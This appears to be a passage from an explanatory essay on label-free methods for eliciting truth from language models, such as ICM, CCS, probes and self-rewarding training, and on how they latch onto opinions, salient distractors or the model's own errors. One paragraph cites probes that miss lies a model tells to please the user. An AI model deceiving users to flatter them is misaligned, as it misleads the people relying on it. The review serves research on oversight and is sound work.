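Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had labelled 256 examples. ICM's designers confirmed that the settings were correct, and other researchers reported similar problems. Someone with the correct labels could have stopped the search when accuracy peaked, but ICM is meant for cases where those labels aren't available.

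### Coherent labels for opposing views

ICM can also find labels that match a group's opinions. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used it to label survey questions as Democrats, Republicans or the people of a particular country would answer them. They then put these labels in a prompt and asked a Llama model to predict the group's answers to other questions. The model was right 81.9 per cent of the time on American political questions, compared with 81.0 per cent when the prompt contained the group's real answers. On an international survey the figures were 71.7 and 71.2 per cent.

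Mahbub and colleagues also changed some of ICM's labels at random, keeping their accuracy the same but making them less coherent. The model's predictions on both surveys then got about eight points worse. Coherence therefore helps a model extend a set of labels to new questions, even when it does not make the labels more accurate. Presumably it would also help a model extend a set of falsehoods.

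The prompt specified whose opinions the model should give, and the same score worked for both political parties. Where the parties disagree about a matter of fact, they can't both be right. So a high score shows that the labels fit some point of view the model can represent, but that point of view may be false.

When a label-free method gives wrong answers, the model may lack the right concept, or it may have the concept while the method selects another. The question may also have no right answer.

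### When the wanted concept is missing

Wen and colleagues designed one test that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The model had to judge which poem was better, but the prompt did not include this preference. ICM did no better than chance.

The model can presumably tell whether a poem contains the word. But it has no reason to think "better" means that, so the right interpretation is not among its candidates, which makes them a bad lot in the strict sense. Searching longer would not help, because nothing in the poems or in the model's training indicates this person's taste. She would have to label some poems or say what she likes.

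The same could happen with a question of fact. If a model were trained only on biology written before 1870, labels that agree with Darwin's pangenesis might be easy to predict from one another, and a search for coherent labels would be unlikely to produce ones that agree with modern genetics.

Mahbub and colleagues found less extreme cases. ICM did not significantly improve the results for Nigeria or Russia, and it made the results for Brazil worse. They suggest that the model's training data may have included too little text, or unrepresentative text, from some populations. In these cases, people's answers to the questions on which the model was least certain improved the model more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions.

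### When another feature outranks the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when other features compete strongly with truth. The methods they tested included bootstrapping, CCS and principal component analysis, but not ICM. In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was given a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and had to judge which was correct. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and added to the prompt that a professor had given its answer.

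The professor's answer was therefore no help, yet it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting it in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2. The methods had done better on the same problems without the professor, so the model represented something about which solution was correct. This means truth was in the lot of candidate features, where it competed with the professor's opinion.

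Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion does more harm because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they inferred each feature's salience from the harm it did. Testing the explanation would require measuring salience separately and using it to predict which features will mislead the methods.

They also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated, in which left-wing statements were no more or less likely to be correct than others. Every method tracked political leaning when the prompt was about political leaning, and nearly all of them still did when it was about factual correctness. Similarly, when the prompt was about whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

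The political result is harder to interpret than the maths one because a small model may not encode whether many of the politicians' claims were correct. If so, no way of ranking its features would identify the correct ones. The result is clearer evidence that the prompt did not control which feature the methods found.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to remove distracting features before training a probe. The method sorts the pairs into clusters with similar activations and normalises each cluster separately, whereas CCS normalises the whole set at once.

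An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose half the film reviews in a set end in "Banana" and half in "Shed". One activation is 5 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −5 for the other two combinations. It is also 1 higher if the text is true and 1 lower if it is false. Across the whole set, the 5s and −5s for "positive" texts average zero, so subtracting the average does not remove them. Within the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" text has the 5 and every "negative" text has the −5, so subtracting each group's average leaves only the 1 or −1 for truth. The clusters don't separate true texts from false ones, because the method clusters the average of each pair, and every pair contains one true text and one false one.

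On reviews with random words added, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 53 to 77 per cent and that of principal component analysis from 51 to 81 per cent. When the prompt contained the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS improved from 56 to 77 per cent, but principal component analysis improved by only one point. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiment in which Alice refuses to say "company". CCS was accurate in that test on three models even without cluster normalisation, so the distraction may not affect most models.

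Cluster normalisation removes rivals from the lot only if they divide the texts into recognisable groups. It made no appreciable difference when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the maths problems with the professor, possibly because the professor gives a different number in each problem, so the activations may not form useful clusters. The method also can't separate the model's own knowledge from its representation of a character's knowledge. On a set of tricky claims, asking for the answers of a careful "Professor Smith" raised the accuracy of CCS from about 66 to 76 per cent, with or without clustering.

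Training on a model's own answers can make a ranking error permanent. In one common scheme, the model answers a question many times, and training rewards the answer it gives most often. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this and similar schemes strengthen whatever preferences the model started with. If the model gives the right answer in 40 per cent of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 60 per cent, training will push it towards always giving the wrong one. The right answer was in the lot at first, but the model may eventually stop producing it.

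Performance rose and then fell with every scheme of this kind that He and colleagues tested. Training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse, even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse to wrong labels that reinforce themselves. Leaving out the wrong labels kept performance stable, but the researchers had to know which ones were wrong.

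### When there may be no fact to find

Some questions have no answer that a method could discover. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with normative political claims, such as the claim that the law should recognise the right to bear arms as part of personal liberty. They wanted methods to give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

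They measured how much of the spread in the scores came from differences among the maths solutions. If those solutions scored 1 or −1 and every political claim scored 0, the figure would be 100 per cent. If half the political claims also scored 1 and half −1, it would be 50 per cent. Every label-free method was below 60 per cent, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

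CCS failed in a different way, by learning to tell maths from politics. Canavan and colleagues accept that their mixture was artificial and made this easy. Bootstrapping's overconfidence is more worrying, because real data sets are also likely to contain questions the model should be uncertain about.

Some philosophers think that political and moral claims can be true. Even so, a method should not give claims about gun rights scores as confident as those it gives arithmetic unless the model has comparably good grounds for both. A bad lot leaves out the true hypothesis. If there is no fact of the matter about a claim, there is no true hypothesis to leave out, so the lot is not bad in this sense, even though neither "true" nor "false" fits. The methods could have given these claims middling scores but did not.

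In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to everyday moral judgements. For all four models tested, at least 81 per cent of its labels matched crowdworkers' labels. Agreement was lowest on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. With the smaller of two Llama models, ICM matched the crowdworkers on 60 per cent of these, compared with 86 per cent of questions about commonsense morality. The results show that the models represent common moral opinions, but not whether those opinions are correct.

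### Combining probes and adding easy examples

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to combine many probes, because even if the most salient feature is not the truth, a less salient one might be. They used up to 256 probes, which either had random weights or came from principal component analysis. In one version, they went through the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed on most examples with the combined verdict of the probes before it.

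This assumes that the truth is in the lot and that the probes agree mainly because they detect the truth. If 101 probes are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if they all follow a professor who is right half the time, the vote will also be right half the time. Combinations of probes from principal component analysis avoided following political leaning on the fact-checked statements but followed toxicity on the online comments.

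The other remedy is to add easy labeled examples, in this case statements about which of two numbers is larger. Canavan and colleagues either trained a probe on both the easy labels and the CCS loss or gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy examples. They hoped that the label-free part would find candidate concepts and the easy labels would identify which one was truth.

Easy labels, like the extra bits in Burns's plan for choosing from a list of features, can't add a missing candidate. They can remove a rival only if its answers to the easy questions differ from the labels. They usually won't remove "what most people think", since easy questions are the ones most people get right. The remedy also assumes that whatever marks the truth on easy questions does so on hard ones.

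Other experiments cast doubt on this assumption. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts worked well on other simple facts but poorly on harder factual tasks, some of which involved lists of cities. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but missed lies told to please the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on all of them. So the model had a feature that worked on all these kinds of data, but labels from only one area were not enough to find it.

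Canavan and colleagues found that both remedies sometimes helped but neither worked reliably. They tested only Llama 3.1 models, which date from 2024, and did not test methods that retrain the whole model. Today's much more capable models probably represent more of the correct answers, but they may also represent people's opinions better, so it is hard to predict whether label-free training would pick out truth more often.

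### Why the failures go unnoticed

Researchers found all these failures by comparing the methods' answers with labels they already had, but someone who needs a label-free method has no labels for her own questions. A high score doesn't show her that a method has found the truth, because coherent opinions can score highly too. Agreement among several methods doesn't show it either, since they may all be picking up the same professor's opinions. If she rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, agreement may rise from 60 to 100 per cent while accuracy falls from 40 per cent to zero.

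She also can't tell how many of her training examples are correct. In another test on maths solutions, CCS and principal component analysis did significantly worse when every solution in the training set was correct. When every solution was wrong, both methods did as well as they did on a balanced set, or better, which surprised the researchers.

Testing the method first on questions that experts can answer gives only limited reassurance, because where the experts are mistaken, a method that always reports their opinion will outscore one that always reports the truth. If the experts are wrong about 5 per cent of the questions, the first method will score 100 per cent against their labels and the second will score 95 per cent.

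Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on data that contain the difficulties of real use, such as salient features that compete with the truth. Such tests can expose a weak method, but they include only the competing features someone has thought of. A researcher who has ruled out a professor's opinion, political leaning and odd punctuation may still have overlooked the feature her method tracks.
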